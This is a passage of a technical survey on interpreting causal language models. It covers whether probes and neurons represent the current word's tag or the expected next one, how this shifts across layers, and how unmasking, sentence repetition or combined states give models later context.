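This happens because the prefix nearly always determines the current tag but not the next word. In the example sentence, the unit is active at "the" because a noun is likely, but the next word is "old". Scoring against the shifted tag counts this as an error, although the unit responded correctly to the model's prediction.

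Results from Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, give an idea of how large this handicap can be. They trained small left-to-right networks to predict Universal Dependencies tags. Networks that predicted the current word's tag were right 93% of the time, and those that predicted the next word's tag were right 50% of the time. With randomly shuffled labels, accuracy was 21%. A larger network would predict the next tag better, but its maximum possible accuracy would still be lower than for the current tag. Comparing a probe's raw accuracy on the two labels therefore can't show which of them a state mainly represents.

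Saphra and Lopez argued that researchers should compare a language model's state with the next word's tag, because the model uses that state to predict the next word. They measured how strongly the activations of a recurrent language model correlated with those of networks that tagged either the current word or the next one. For Universal Dependencies tags, the correlation was much lower with the current-word tagger than with the next-word tagger, but for the finer Penn Treebank tags it was often slightly higher. Whether researchers use the current or the next word's tag can therefore change which tag set a model appears to represent best.

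### Current, expected and actual categories

"Next tag" can mean either the category the model predicts for the next word or the category that word actually has. A state can contain the current word's category, as far as the prefix settles it, and the model's full prediction for the next. The last-layer state must contain that prediction, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from that state. No state can contain more information about the actual next category than the prefix reveals.

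To calculate the expected category, a researcher can add up the model's probabilities for all possible next words v:

$$q_t(k) = \sum_v P(v \mid w_1,\ldots,w_t)\; P(\text{tag of } v = k \mid w_1,\ldots,w_t, v)$$

If the model gives "house" a probability of 0.10 after "the old", and "house" would be a noun there with probability 0.98, it adds 0.098 to the total for nouns.

*Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen, 2022) used this sum to study how people read. Its categories were Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG) supertags, which specify what a word combines with on each side. A verb with an object has the supertag (S\NP)/NP, meaning that it combines with a noun phrase on its right (/NP) and another on its left (\NP) to form a sentence (S).

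Arehalli and colleagues trained four LSTMs to predict both the next word and the supertag of the word just read. The most probable supertag was correct for 84.1% to 84.5% of words, while a bidirectional tagger from earlier work reached 94.1%. Reading direction accounts for some of this difference. In "The squirrels gathered", for example, the supertag of "gathered" depends on whether "near the tree" or "a few acorns" follows.

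The networks had no output for the next word's supertag, so the researchers obtained it from the sum. The current category and the expected one were therefore derived from the same state in different ways. A word has high syntactic surprisal if its likely supertags had a low probability before it appeared. In "the newfound microbes were", "microbes" had low syntactic surprisal but high ordinary surprisal, because the models gave a high probability to a noun but a low probability to that particular one. In "girls trying to save up", "trying" had high surprisal of both kinds.

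Syntactic surprisal also rose at the disambiguating word in all three types of garden-path sentence tested. Adding it to ordinary surprisal raised the predicted slowdown of human readers, but the prediction was still about ten times too small. Since training on supertags also shaped the LSTMs' states, the 84% accuracy doesn't show how much an ordinary language model represents about the current word.

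For a large transformer, looking up each token's most common tag is a quick way to approximate the second factor in the sum. This works for "the" but not for "duck" or for a partial word such as "happi". A more careful method is to add each of the most likely next words to the prefix and run a tagger on the result.

### Tests that separate the two

The simplest test keeps the current word the same and changes which words are likely to come next. A noun is very likely after "She opened the", while words such as "most" and "best" are likely after "It was one of the". A unit that detects determiners should respond equally to "the" in both prefixes, but a unit that predicts a noun as the next word should be more active in the first.

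The reverse test changes the current word's category and keeps the expected next category the same. A noun is likely after "She opened the", "She opened the old" and "She drank a bottle of", which end in a determiner, an adjective and a preposition respectively. A unit that represents an expected noun should be active at the end of all three.

We can run a version of the first test on the invented counts. Among determiners, a noun follows in 130 of the 160 cases where the unit is on (81%) and in only 10 of the 40 where it is off (25%). If the unit depended only on the current tag, it couldn't separate determiners this way.

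Conditional mutual information combines such comparisons into one number. Let u be the state of the unit (on or off), c the current tag as grouped in the table, and n whether the next word is a noun. The counts give

$$I(u;\,n \mid c) \approx 0.11 \text{ bits} \qquad\qquad I(u;\,c \mid n) \approx 0.18 \text{ bits}$$

The first value measures how much information the unit adds about the next word once the current tag is known. It would be zero if the unit depended only on the current tag. Knowing the current tag leaves about 0.61 bits of uncertainty, and the unit removes almost a fifth of that.

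The second value is larger, but this does not show that the unit mainly represents the current tag, because the actual next word is a poor substitute for the model's expectation. Among words that precede a noun, the unit is on at 93% of determiners but only 20% of nouns. In a pair of nouns such as "stone house", the model usually does not expect the second noun.

The solution is to condition on q, the model's own probability of a noun, instead of on n. In this example, q alone determines whether the unit is on, so I(u; c | q) is exactly zero. For a real unit, a clearly positive value would mean that the unit carries information about the current tag beyond what q already implies.

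These quantities are hard to estimate for a whole state with thousands of dimensions. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes a more practical approach, which measures how much usable information a representation contains beyond a baseline. A researcher could train one probe to predict the current tag from the expected next categories alone, and a second probe that also receives the hidden state. The second probe's improvement over the first shows how much the state adds for probes of that kind.

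Ablation tests what a unit does rather than what it correlates with. The researcher sets the unit to zero, reruns the model and recalculates the total probability of each category for the next word. If the unit promotes nouns, the total for nouns should fall.

Ablating a true determiner detector can cause the same drop, because a model can use the category of "the" to predict a noun. To distinguish these cases, the researcher can measure the unit's direct effect on the output while holding all other units fixed. A strong direct effect on nouns shows that the unit promotes them. A weak one is less informative, since a unit in a middle layer may represent the expected category but affect the output only through later layers. The tests with matched prefixes are still necessary for such units.

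Some units may have no effect on the next word. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), Pythia-70m has more sparse-autoencoder features that mark plural nouns than features that change the verb's number when altered. The remaining features appear to describe the current noun without affecting the predicted number of the verb. They may be used at later positions, as in the pre-caching that Rofin and colleagues describe, or other features may make up for their loss.

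### Units that promote a category

Researchers have examined weights instead of activations to find neurons that promote particular kinds of next token. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers has an output vector, which the layer adds to the state in proportion to the neuron's activation. Multiplying this vector by the output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the neuron makes the tokens with high scores more likely.

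*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to GPT-2 and to WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia text. One vector in GPT-2 promoted "which", "whose", "whom", "where" and "who". In WikiLM, one vector promoted pronouns, and another promoted adverbs such as "largely" and "rapidly".

Graduate students looked for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each sampled vector. In GPT-2, 37% of these tokens fit a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In WikiLM, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. Most of the patterns were about meaning, such as words for drinks, so grammatical categories are only part of what these vectors promote.

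*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of analysis to neurons that recur in models trained from different random starting weights. Some neurons make second-person pronouns, single-digit numbers or years more likely. Such prediction neurons become common after about the middle of the network. Suppression neurons, which make a group of tokens less likely, become more numerous near the end.

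A correlation with the shifted tag isn't enough to show that a neuron predicts the next word's category. For example, a neuron that suppresses years is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it responds when a year is plausible but not certain, and reduces the model's confidence. From its activations alone, the neuron would seem to predict years, but its weights show that it makes them less likely.

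They also found neurons that activate selectively when the current word has a certain grammatical property, such as being plural or a particular verb form. They labeled these properties with tags from spaCy, a standard language-processing package. After finding another neuron that was active when the previous token contained a comma, the researchers reran their tests for specific tokens with the labels shifted by one position. They found many more neurons that respond to the previous token, mostly in layers 4 to 6.

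A unit that tracks the previous word's category can cause the same confusion in the other direction. If it is active after determiners, it will be active at "old" in "the old house" and at "house" in "the house", so it may look like a detector for adjectives and nouns. It is therefore safer to score a unit against the tags of the previous, current and next words before naming it.

The prompts used in automatic labelling can lead to this mistake. *FADE* (2025), like *NeuronScope*, prompts a language model to avoid descriptions that rely on later words. *FADE* also prompts it to describe the tokens on which a feature activates, which steers the answer toward the current token. If a feature activates when a noun is expected next, the labeller would be given many examples of "the" and "old" and would probably write "determiners and adjectives".

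*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) instead uses a feature's weights to calculate separate scores for the tokens that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. A feature for expected nouns could then have "the" in the first group and nouns in the second. The paper adds that some features match no recognisable token in either group because they direct attention between positions.

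The two kinds of category could share mechanisms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) finds groups of next tokens that GPT-2 predicts by a process similar to the one it uses to identify parts of speech. Some units could therefore contribute to both tasks and show an effect in both matched-prefix tests.

### How the balance changes between layers

In a transformer, the state at a word begins as a vector for that word and ends as the basis for predicting the next one. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, tracked this change in small six-layer models. They grouped the states in each layer into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a state's cluster gave about the current and next tokens. In the left-to-right model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer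 while information about the next one rose.

Voita and colleagues also tested whether states close to each other belonged to words with the same CCG supertag. They considered the full supertag uninformative for a causal model, which hasn't read the words on the right, so they split it into a left part, such as the subject a verb needs, and a right part, such as its object. Agreement on the left part rose at first, then fell in higher layers as agreement on the right part increased.

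Newer and larger models show a similar change. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) applied the output matrix to the states in every layer of Gemma-2-2B, a method known as the logit lens. In 1,000 Wikipedia passages, states in early layers mostly decoded to the current token and those in late layers to the next one. The change came around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed the same change at different depths.

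The table gives the main decoded tokens at three words from a passage containing "musical chord into the":

| Current word | Layers 0–6 | Layers 14–17 | Layers 21–26 | Actual next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| musical | musical | musical | instrument | chord |
| chord | chord | itself | into | into |
| into | into | unrelated tokens | its | the |

At "musical", the model predicted "instrument" but the next word was "chord", so it got the category right despite missing the word. The same is true at "into", if possessives such as "its" count as determiners.

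Information about the current word may still be present in later layers even when it is harder to find there, because the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues also applies to the last state. Clustering and nearest neighbours detect only what is prominent in a state, and the logit lens detects only what lies along the directions that the output matrix uses. A trained probe may still recover the current word's tag well in late layers, as Bondielli and colleagues' probes did for most tags in layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3-8B.

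A token can also become harder to recover from its own state for a reason unrelated to the next word. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to recover the current token, its neighbours on the left and the next token. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, accuracy for the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in early layers. Other tokens didn't show this drop.

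Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into four pieces, the last of which is "astern". Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces information about the pieces with a representation of the whole word. If so, the word's category could remain easy to read even after a probe can no longer identify "astern".

The layer at which a model settles on its prediction also varies with the predicted word's category. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) measured the first layer at which a model's final prediction already ranked highest. It used the tuned lens, which adds a trained linear adjustment to each layer before applying the output matrix. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, a predicted determiner first ranked highest around layer 5 on average, while predicted nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

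An early layer may rank "the" first without using much information from the prefix. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language sample, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Around 80% of these early predictions later changed. Determiners are among the most frequent tokens, so some early determiner predictions are default guesses that happened to be right.

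Gupta and colleagues checked that the lens did not create this pattern. When they trained it with 1,000 times fewer updates for the most frequent token, that token still dominated the early layers. They also compared each layer's top guess with the final prediction. At layer 10, the two matched almost twice as often for determiners, prepositions and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

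Their measure follows individual tokens, so the model could predict that some noun will follow well before it predicts "house". Adding up the lens's probabilities by category in each layer would test this. Because predictions can change from layer to layer, comparing a unit in an early layer with the model's final prediction can fail even if the unit matches the prediction available at that layer.

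### Expectations beyond the next word

A unit that is active at both "the" and "old" might represent that the phrase's main noun is still to come, rather than the next word's category. "The very old house" can distinguish the two. At "very", the next word is probably an adjective but the phrase still needs its noun, so a unit that represents the missing noun should stay active, while one that represents a noun as the next word should switch off.

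*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of how well a single hidden state predicts later tokens. It copied one state from GPT-J-6B into another run of the same model, which was given a short prompt trained to bring out those tokens. The second run predicted tokens after the next one with up to about 48% accuracy, and did best with states from middle layers. A baseline that used only the preceding token reached 20.1%.

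These figures probably overstate how much information an ordinary state contains about later tokens. Pal and colleagues sampled only positions where the model had correctly predicted the next token, which are likely to be easier than average. Their method also gives the receiving run the tokens generated in between. After the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the run can use the word "New" as well as the copied state to predict "York".

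In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested larger models with linear probes that received only one state. In ordinary text, the probes became steadily less accurate as they predicted tokens further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, no probe in any layer of the three models did better than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

Rhyming couplets gave a different result. At the line break after the first line, probes could predict the rhyme word the model would end the second line with, about eight tokens later. To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of cases. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although the probes had also worked well there. Those models relied on the state at the first line's last word instead.

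In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied a case where the next word depends on the one after it. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer "accountant" requires the article "an". At "is", the 14-billion-parameter model had active features for "accountant" and others that promoted "a" or "an". It produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always produced "a".

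Setting the features for the expected noun to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" where it was correct, but hardly affected the choice of "a". When a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely. Multiplying random features did not help. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the noun features act partly through the features for the article.

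The "accountant" features appear to represent the word in general, not just plans to use it. Such a feature can be active on "accountant" itself and at "is", two positions earlier. At "is", the current tag is a verb and the shifted tag is a determiner, so neither would identify the feature as one for a noun.

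## Probing a causal model after it has read the whole sentence

Full-sentence labels are a fair target for a causal model's states if those states include information from the whole sentence. Researchers can do this by removing the causal mask, giving the model the sentence twice, or combining the state at a word with the states at later words. These methods change the model to different degrees, so a good score isn't always evidence about the model as it normally generates text.

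In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used five-word sentences built like "the dog bit the vet" and trained probes to predict, from a model's state at each word, a property such as whether the object is animate. When a causal Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters read the sentences normally, the probes mostly failed at words before the one that had the property. With BERT, they did well at every word.

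### Removing the causal mask

To remove the mask, a researcher replaces its minus-infinity entries with zeros, so that every position can attend to every other. The weights stay the same, but they were trained without attention to later words.

*LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with linear probes on frozen states. The researchers first removed the causal mask and changed nothing else. They then briefly trained the unmasked models to predict hidden tokens, each at the position before it, using the text on both sides. This took 100 minutes for the larger models. The training text came from Wikipedia, which the models had probably seen already, so they presumably learned little except how to use later words.

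| Model | Condition | Chunking | Entities | Part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | causal | 88.23 | 96.59 | 91.53 |
| | unmasked | 78.24 | 92.31 | 90.62 |
| | unmasked and trained | 91.61 | 97.16 | 92.61 |
| Mistral-7B | causal | 87.53 | 96.52 | 90.86 |
| | unmasked | 85.66 | 97.14 | 90.70 |
| | unmasked and trained | 91.17 | 97.18 | 92.35 |

Chunking means dividing a sentence into short phrases that don't overlap. Removing the mask lowered Llama-2-7B's chunking score by 10 points, even though it gave every state access to more text. Mistral-7B lost much less, and its states were almost the same with and without the mask. BehnamGhader and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B's developers used some form of bidirectional attention in training.

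After the brief training, both models scored higher than with the mask. The entity gains look small partly because the scores count single words, most of which aren't part of a name. Besides the attention, the comparison also changes which state represents each word. In the trained models, the researchers took that state from one position earlier, because that is where the model had learned to predict hidden tokens.

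Unmasking can also make a state less informative about earlier words. After the same training, Feng and colleagues found that the states of their unmasked small Llama model predicted the subject's animacy less well the further they were from the subject. The causal version didn't show this decline, and further training on whole-sentence similarity largely removed it from the unmasked one. Unmasking therefore does more than add information about later words to the original state.

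### Fine-tuning without the mask

*Looking Right is Sometimes Right*, by David Dukić and Jan Šnajder (2024), fine-tunes unmasked models directly on labelled text. The researchers divided the 32 layers of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B into four groups of eight and tried all 16 ways of keeping or removing the mask in each group. Besides named entities and chunking, they tested event triggers (words that indicate an event, such as "combat") and restaurant reviews, where the model had to find what the reviewer commented on and whether the comment was positive or negative. These are the F1 scores on test data:

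| Task | Llama2-7B, mask kept | Removed in all layers | Best combination | Mistral-7B, mask kept | Removed in all layers | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.744 | 0.908 | 0.920 | 0.756 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| Chunking | 0.864 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.872 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| Event triggers | 0.574 | 0.584 | 0.616 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.639 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.482 | 0.402 | 0.546 | 0.553 | 0.641 | 0.659 |

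For entities, Llama2-7B did best with only the middle 16 layers unmasked. The best combinations in the table are those with the highest test scores, so their small leads over removing the mask from every layer are slightly overstated.

The large gain for entities makes sense because the start of a name is often uncertain until later words appear. But some of the gain probably comes from seeing the rest of the current word. Dukić and Šnajder predicted each word's label from its first token, so removing the mask lets that token's state use the word's remaining tokens as well as later words. A causal baseline that used the last token of each word would separate the two effects.

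The researchers also trained a causal model and a bidirectional encoder from scratch on the same text, each with 68 million parameters, and fine-tuned versions saved at regular intervals during training. Removing the causal model's mask during fine-tuning did not help and on average lowered its scores. The encoder eventually did better than the causal model on every task except event triggers. The later words were therefore useful for most of the tasks, but fine-tuning did not teach the small causal model to use them.

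A model fine-tuned without a causal mask is different from the one that generates text. It is trained to produce correct labels, and it can't reuse the states of earlier words as ordinary text generation does. Feng and colleagues cite a study in which bidirectional attention made generated text much more repetitive. The rise from 0.744 to 0.908 shows that Llama2-7B is a good starting point for a bidirectional entity tagger, but not that the original model represented those labels at any point while reading.

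### The right-side dependency ratio

Dukić and Šnajder wanted to know why some tasks gain more from later words than others. They ran a dependency parser on the training sentences and counted how many relations of the labelled spans go to the left (L) and to the right (R). The right-side dependency ratio is

$$\frac{R}{L+R}$$

It is 0.593 for entities, 0.518 for chunking, 0.411 for event triggers and 0.397 for restaurant reviews. The table compares it with the change in F1 after removing the mask:

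| Task | Ratio | Llama2-7B, all layers | Llama2-7B, best combination | Mistral-7B, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.593 | +0.164 | +0.176 | +0.171 |
| Chunking | 0.518 | +0.016 | +0.021 | +0.020 |
| Event triggers | 0.411 | +0.010 | +0.042 | +0.042 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.397 | −0.080 | +0.064 | +0.088 |

When Llama2-7B has no mask in any layer, the ratio ranks the four tasks correctly. In the other two columns, it correctly ranks entities first but reverses the order of the other three. The ratio is also a poor guide to the size of the gains, since it is only slightly higher for entities than for chunking, while the gain is about ten times as large.

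Dukić and Šnajder link Llama2-7B's drop in score on restaurant reviews to their low ratio. But Mistral-7B gained 0.088 on the same reviews, and a property of the text can't explain why the two models respond in opposite ways. The difference is more likely because Mistral-7B works better with unmasking, as the frozen probes showed. The restaurant data also contain only about 2,700 training sentences, compared with 14,000 for entities, so Llama2-7B has little data to adapt with.

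The ratio doesn't measure uncertainty about the label. In "the dog bit the vet", the first "the" has its head on the right, but a chunker can already label it as the start of a noun phrase. In "Will Smith arrived", the label of "Will" depends on the verb, even though the two words need not be directly linked. The share of words whose label would change with a different continuation would probably predict the gains better.

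### Repeating the sentence

Repeating the sentence gives a model access to later words without changing its attention mask. The researcher feeds the model the sentence twice and uses the states from the second copy. The matrix below shows this for "Will Smith arrived". Each row is a position the model is processing, and a 1 marks a position it can attend to.

| | Will (1st) | Smith (1st) | arrived (1st) | Will (2nd) | Smith (2nd) | arrived (2nd) |
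|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will (1st) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smith (1st) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| arrived (1st) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Will (2nd) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smith (2nd) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| arrived (2nd) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top left quarter is the ordinary causal mask for a three-word sentence. The bottom left quarter contains only ones, because the whole first copy comes before every word of the second. When the model reads "Will" again, it can attend to the first "arrived", which shows that "Will" is part of a name. Changing the sentence to "Will Smith arrive?" could change the state at the second "Will" but not at the first.

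Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, extend this analysis to k copies. The attention matrix then has k(k + 1)/2 blocks that are not entirely zero, and k(k − 1)/2 of them contain only ones. The share of such full blocks is

$$\frac{k(k-1)/2}{k(k+1)/2} = \frac{k-1}{k+1}$$

This is one third for two copies, one half for three and 0.8 for nine. The researchers argue that attention therefore comes closer to full bidirectionality with each copy. However, every word in the second copy already has access to the whole sentence, so a third copy makes no more of it available. A third copy can still help with the computation. The second "Will" attends to a state at the first "Smith" that the model computed before reading "arrived". In a third copy, "Will" can attend to the second "Smith", whose state already reflects "arrived".

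Kukić and colleagues fine-tuned seven causal models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The four tasks covered entities, event triggers, restaurant reviews and slot labelling (finding details such as dates in requests to a bank or hotel). The table shows F1 averaged over the four tasks. "Best" is the highest of the averages with one, two, four or eight extra copies.

| Model | No repetition | One extra copy | Best (extra copies) | Middle layers unmasked | All layers unmasked |
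|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 73.50 | 81.69 | 82.84 (4) | 81.79 | 79.20 |
| Gemma2-2B | 70.47 | 81.75 | 82.23 (2) | 81.33 | 81.21 |
| Gemma2-9B | 72.81 | 82.58 | 82.60 (2) | 82.51 | 82.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.44 | 83.08 | 83.79 (4) | 83.35 | 83.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.88 | 78.19 | 79.69 (4) | 76.60 | 75.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.27 | 80.80 | 81.02 (8) | 78.94 | 78.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.89 | 79.98 | 81.18 (4) | 79.73 | 78.86 |

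One extra copy raised the average by 8 to 15 points. Further copies never added more than 1.5 points, and the gains usually levelled off at two or four copies. Kukić and colleagues suggest that additional copies let the model do more processing for each token. That fits the small gains from further copies, which can't come from new information about the sentence.

The evidence that repetition beats unmasking is weaker. Two or more extra copies gave the best score in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and task, but this method had three chances to score best in each combination, while each type of unmasking had one. With a single extra copy, repetition beat middle-layer unmasking in five of the seven models, three of them by less than half a point.

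On entities, Mistral-7B scored 77.88 without repetition, 93.67 with one extra copy and 93.69 with all layers unmasked. Since the two methods gave nearly the same score, the low baseline must come mainly from the text that the state could not cover. As in the 2024 study, this includes the rest of the current word, because Kukić and colleagues also used the first token of each word.

Their data also provide another test of the right-side dependency ratio. One extra copy raised average F1 across the seven models by 15.5 points for entities, 11.0 for restaurant reviews and 9.7 for event triggers. The ratio again correctly predicts which task gains most but puts the other two in the wrong order.

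To save computation, the researchers fine-tuned only the lower layers of Mistral-7B and used the states from those layers. States from around layer 19 or 24 of 32 worked about as well as those from the last layer, but those from around layer 9 worked less well. With two extra copies, stopping at layer 24 took about as long as running the whole model on one copy.

All these scores come from fine-tuned models, so they depend heavily on the training. In the 2024 study, Mistral-7B without a mask scored 0.641 on the restaurant reviews. In Kukić and colleagues' study, it scored 0.832 on the same task after longer training with different settings. That difference is larger than the gain of about 11 points from repetition.

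### The second copy in a frozen model

If the model is not retrained, its second-copy states come from the same model that generates text. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) tested a frozen Mistral-7B this way. They compared sentences that share an opening but end differently, such as "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings".

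The researchers averaged the frozen model's states at the opening words of the second copy. These averages were typically more similar when two sentences had endings with the same meaning than when the meanings differed. The states for the opening words therefore contained information about the end of the sentence.

This experiment was about sentence meaning, so it doesn't show whether a probe could recover a corrected tag or arc from the second copy. Kukić and colleagues say that the effect of repetition on the states of single tokens is largely unexplored, and their study does not include frozen models.

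Sentence pairs like the two about "duck" would make a good test. A probe's accuracy in a single run of the model cannot exceed 50% at the first "duck", as in the suffix-swap check, but could reach 100% at the second. A score well above 50% at the second "duck" would show that the frozen model's states carry information about the correct tag once the whole sentence is available. It would not show that the model had this information when it first read the word.

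Such a result would need a control, because the model can usually predict the next word of the second copy by copying it from the first. The state at the second "duck" may therefore encode "quack" as the expected next word, and a probe could infer the tag of "duck" from that. The researcher could train a second probe on context-free vectors for "duck" and "quack". The result would suggest that the state holds more than the two words' identities only if the original probe were more accurate than this one.

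A failure would also be hard to interpret, since a model can copy a sentence without parsing it. Springer and colleagues put an instruction such as "Rewrite the sentence" before the text to encourage the model to use the first copy. Abandoned readings may also interfere, because Ding found that states computed under them still affect later text, and the second copy attends to such states in the first.

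### Combining the states of several words

A researcher can also leave both the model and its input unchanged and give the probe more than one state. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a paper on syntax in neural language models, describes this as the usual approach for dependencies and phrases, where the probe receives the joined states of two words or of a whole span. For the tag of "duck", the input would be

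$$[h_{\text{duck}};\, h_{\text{quack}}]$$

Both states come from a single ordinary pass over the sentence, so this method stays closest to how the model runs when it generates text. Parsers get much of their accuracy from one or two words of lookahead, and a probe may benefit in the same way.

The researcher should choose the later word by a fixed rule, such as always taking the next word. If a probe receives the states of "fish" and its correct head, its input already reveals which words are linked, so it can only show whether the type of link is recoverable. The probe has to score every possible head to test whether the states identify the correct one.

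The probe may also combine the two words itself. If it receives "duck" and "quack", it can learn that a duck that quacks is a bird, even if the model never made that connection. Context-free vectors for the same two words are also a useful control here. A probe that receives only the state at "quack" is a stricter test, because any connection between the two words must already be in that state.

In *Acquiring Bidirectionality via Large and Small Language Models*, Goto, Nagao and Koreeda (2024) instead take the later context from a second model, a small language model of 124 million parameters that they trained to read text from right to left. They joined its state at each token to that of a frozen GPT-2 or Llama2-7B, then trained only a small classifier on the joined states. Entity F1 rose by more than 10 points for both GPT-2 and Llama2-7B.

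In one example, "Jones Medical completes acquisition", the classifier labelled "Jones" as the start of a person's name when it received only GPT-2's state. When it also received the second model's state, it correctly labelled "Jones" as the start of an organisation's name. Adding the second model's state is useful for building a tagger, but GPT-2's state at "Jones" was the same in both cases, so the information that corrected the label came from the second model.
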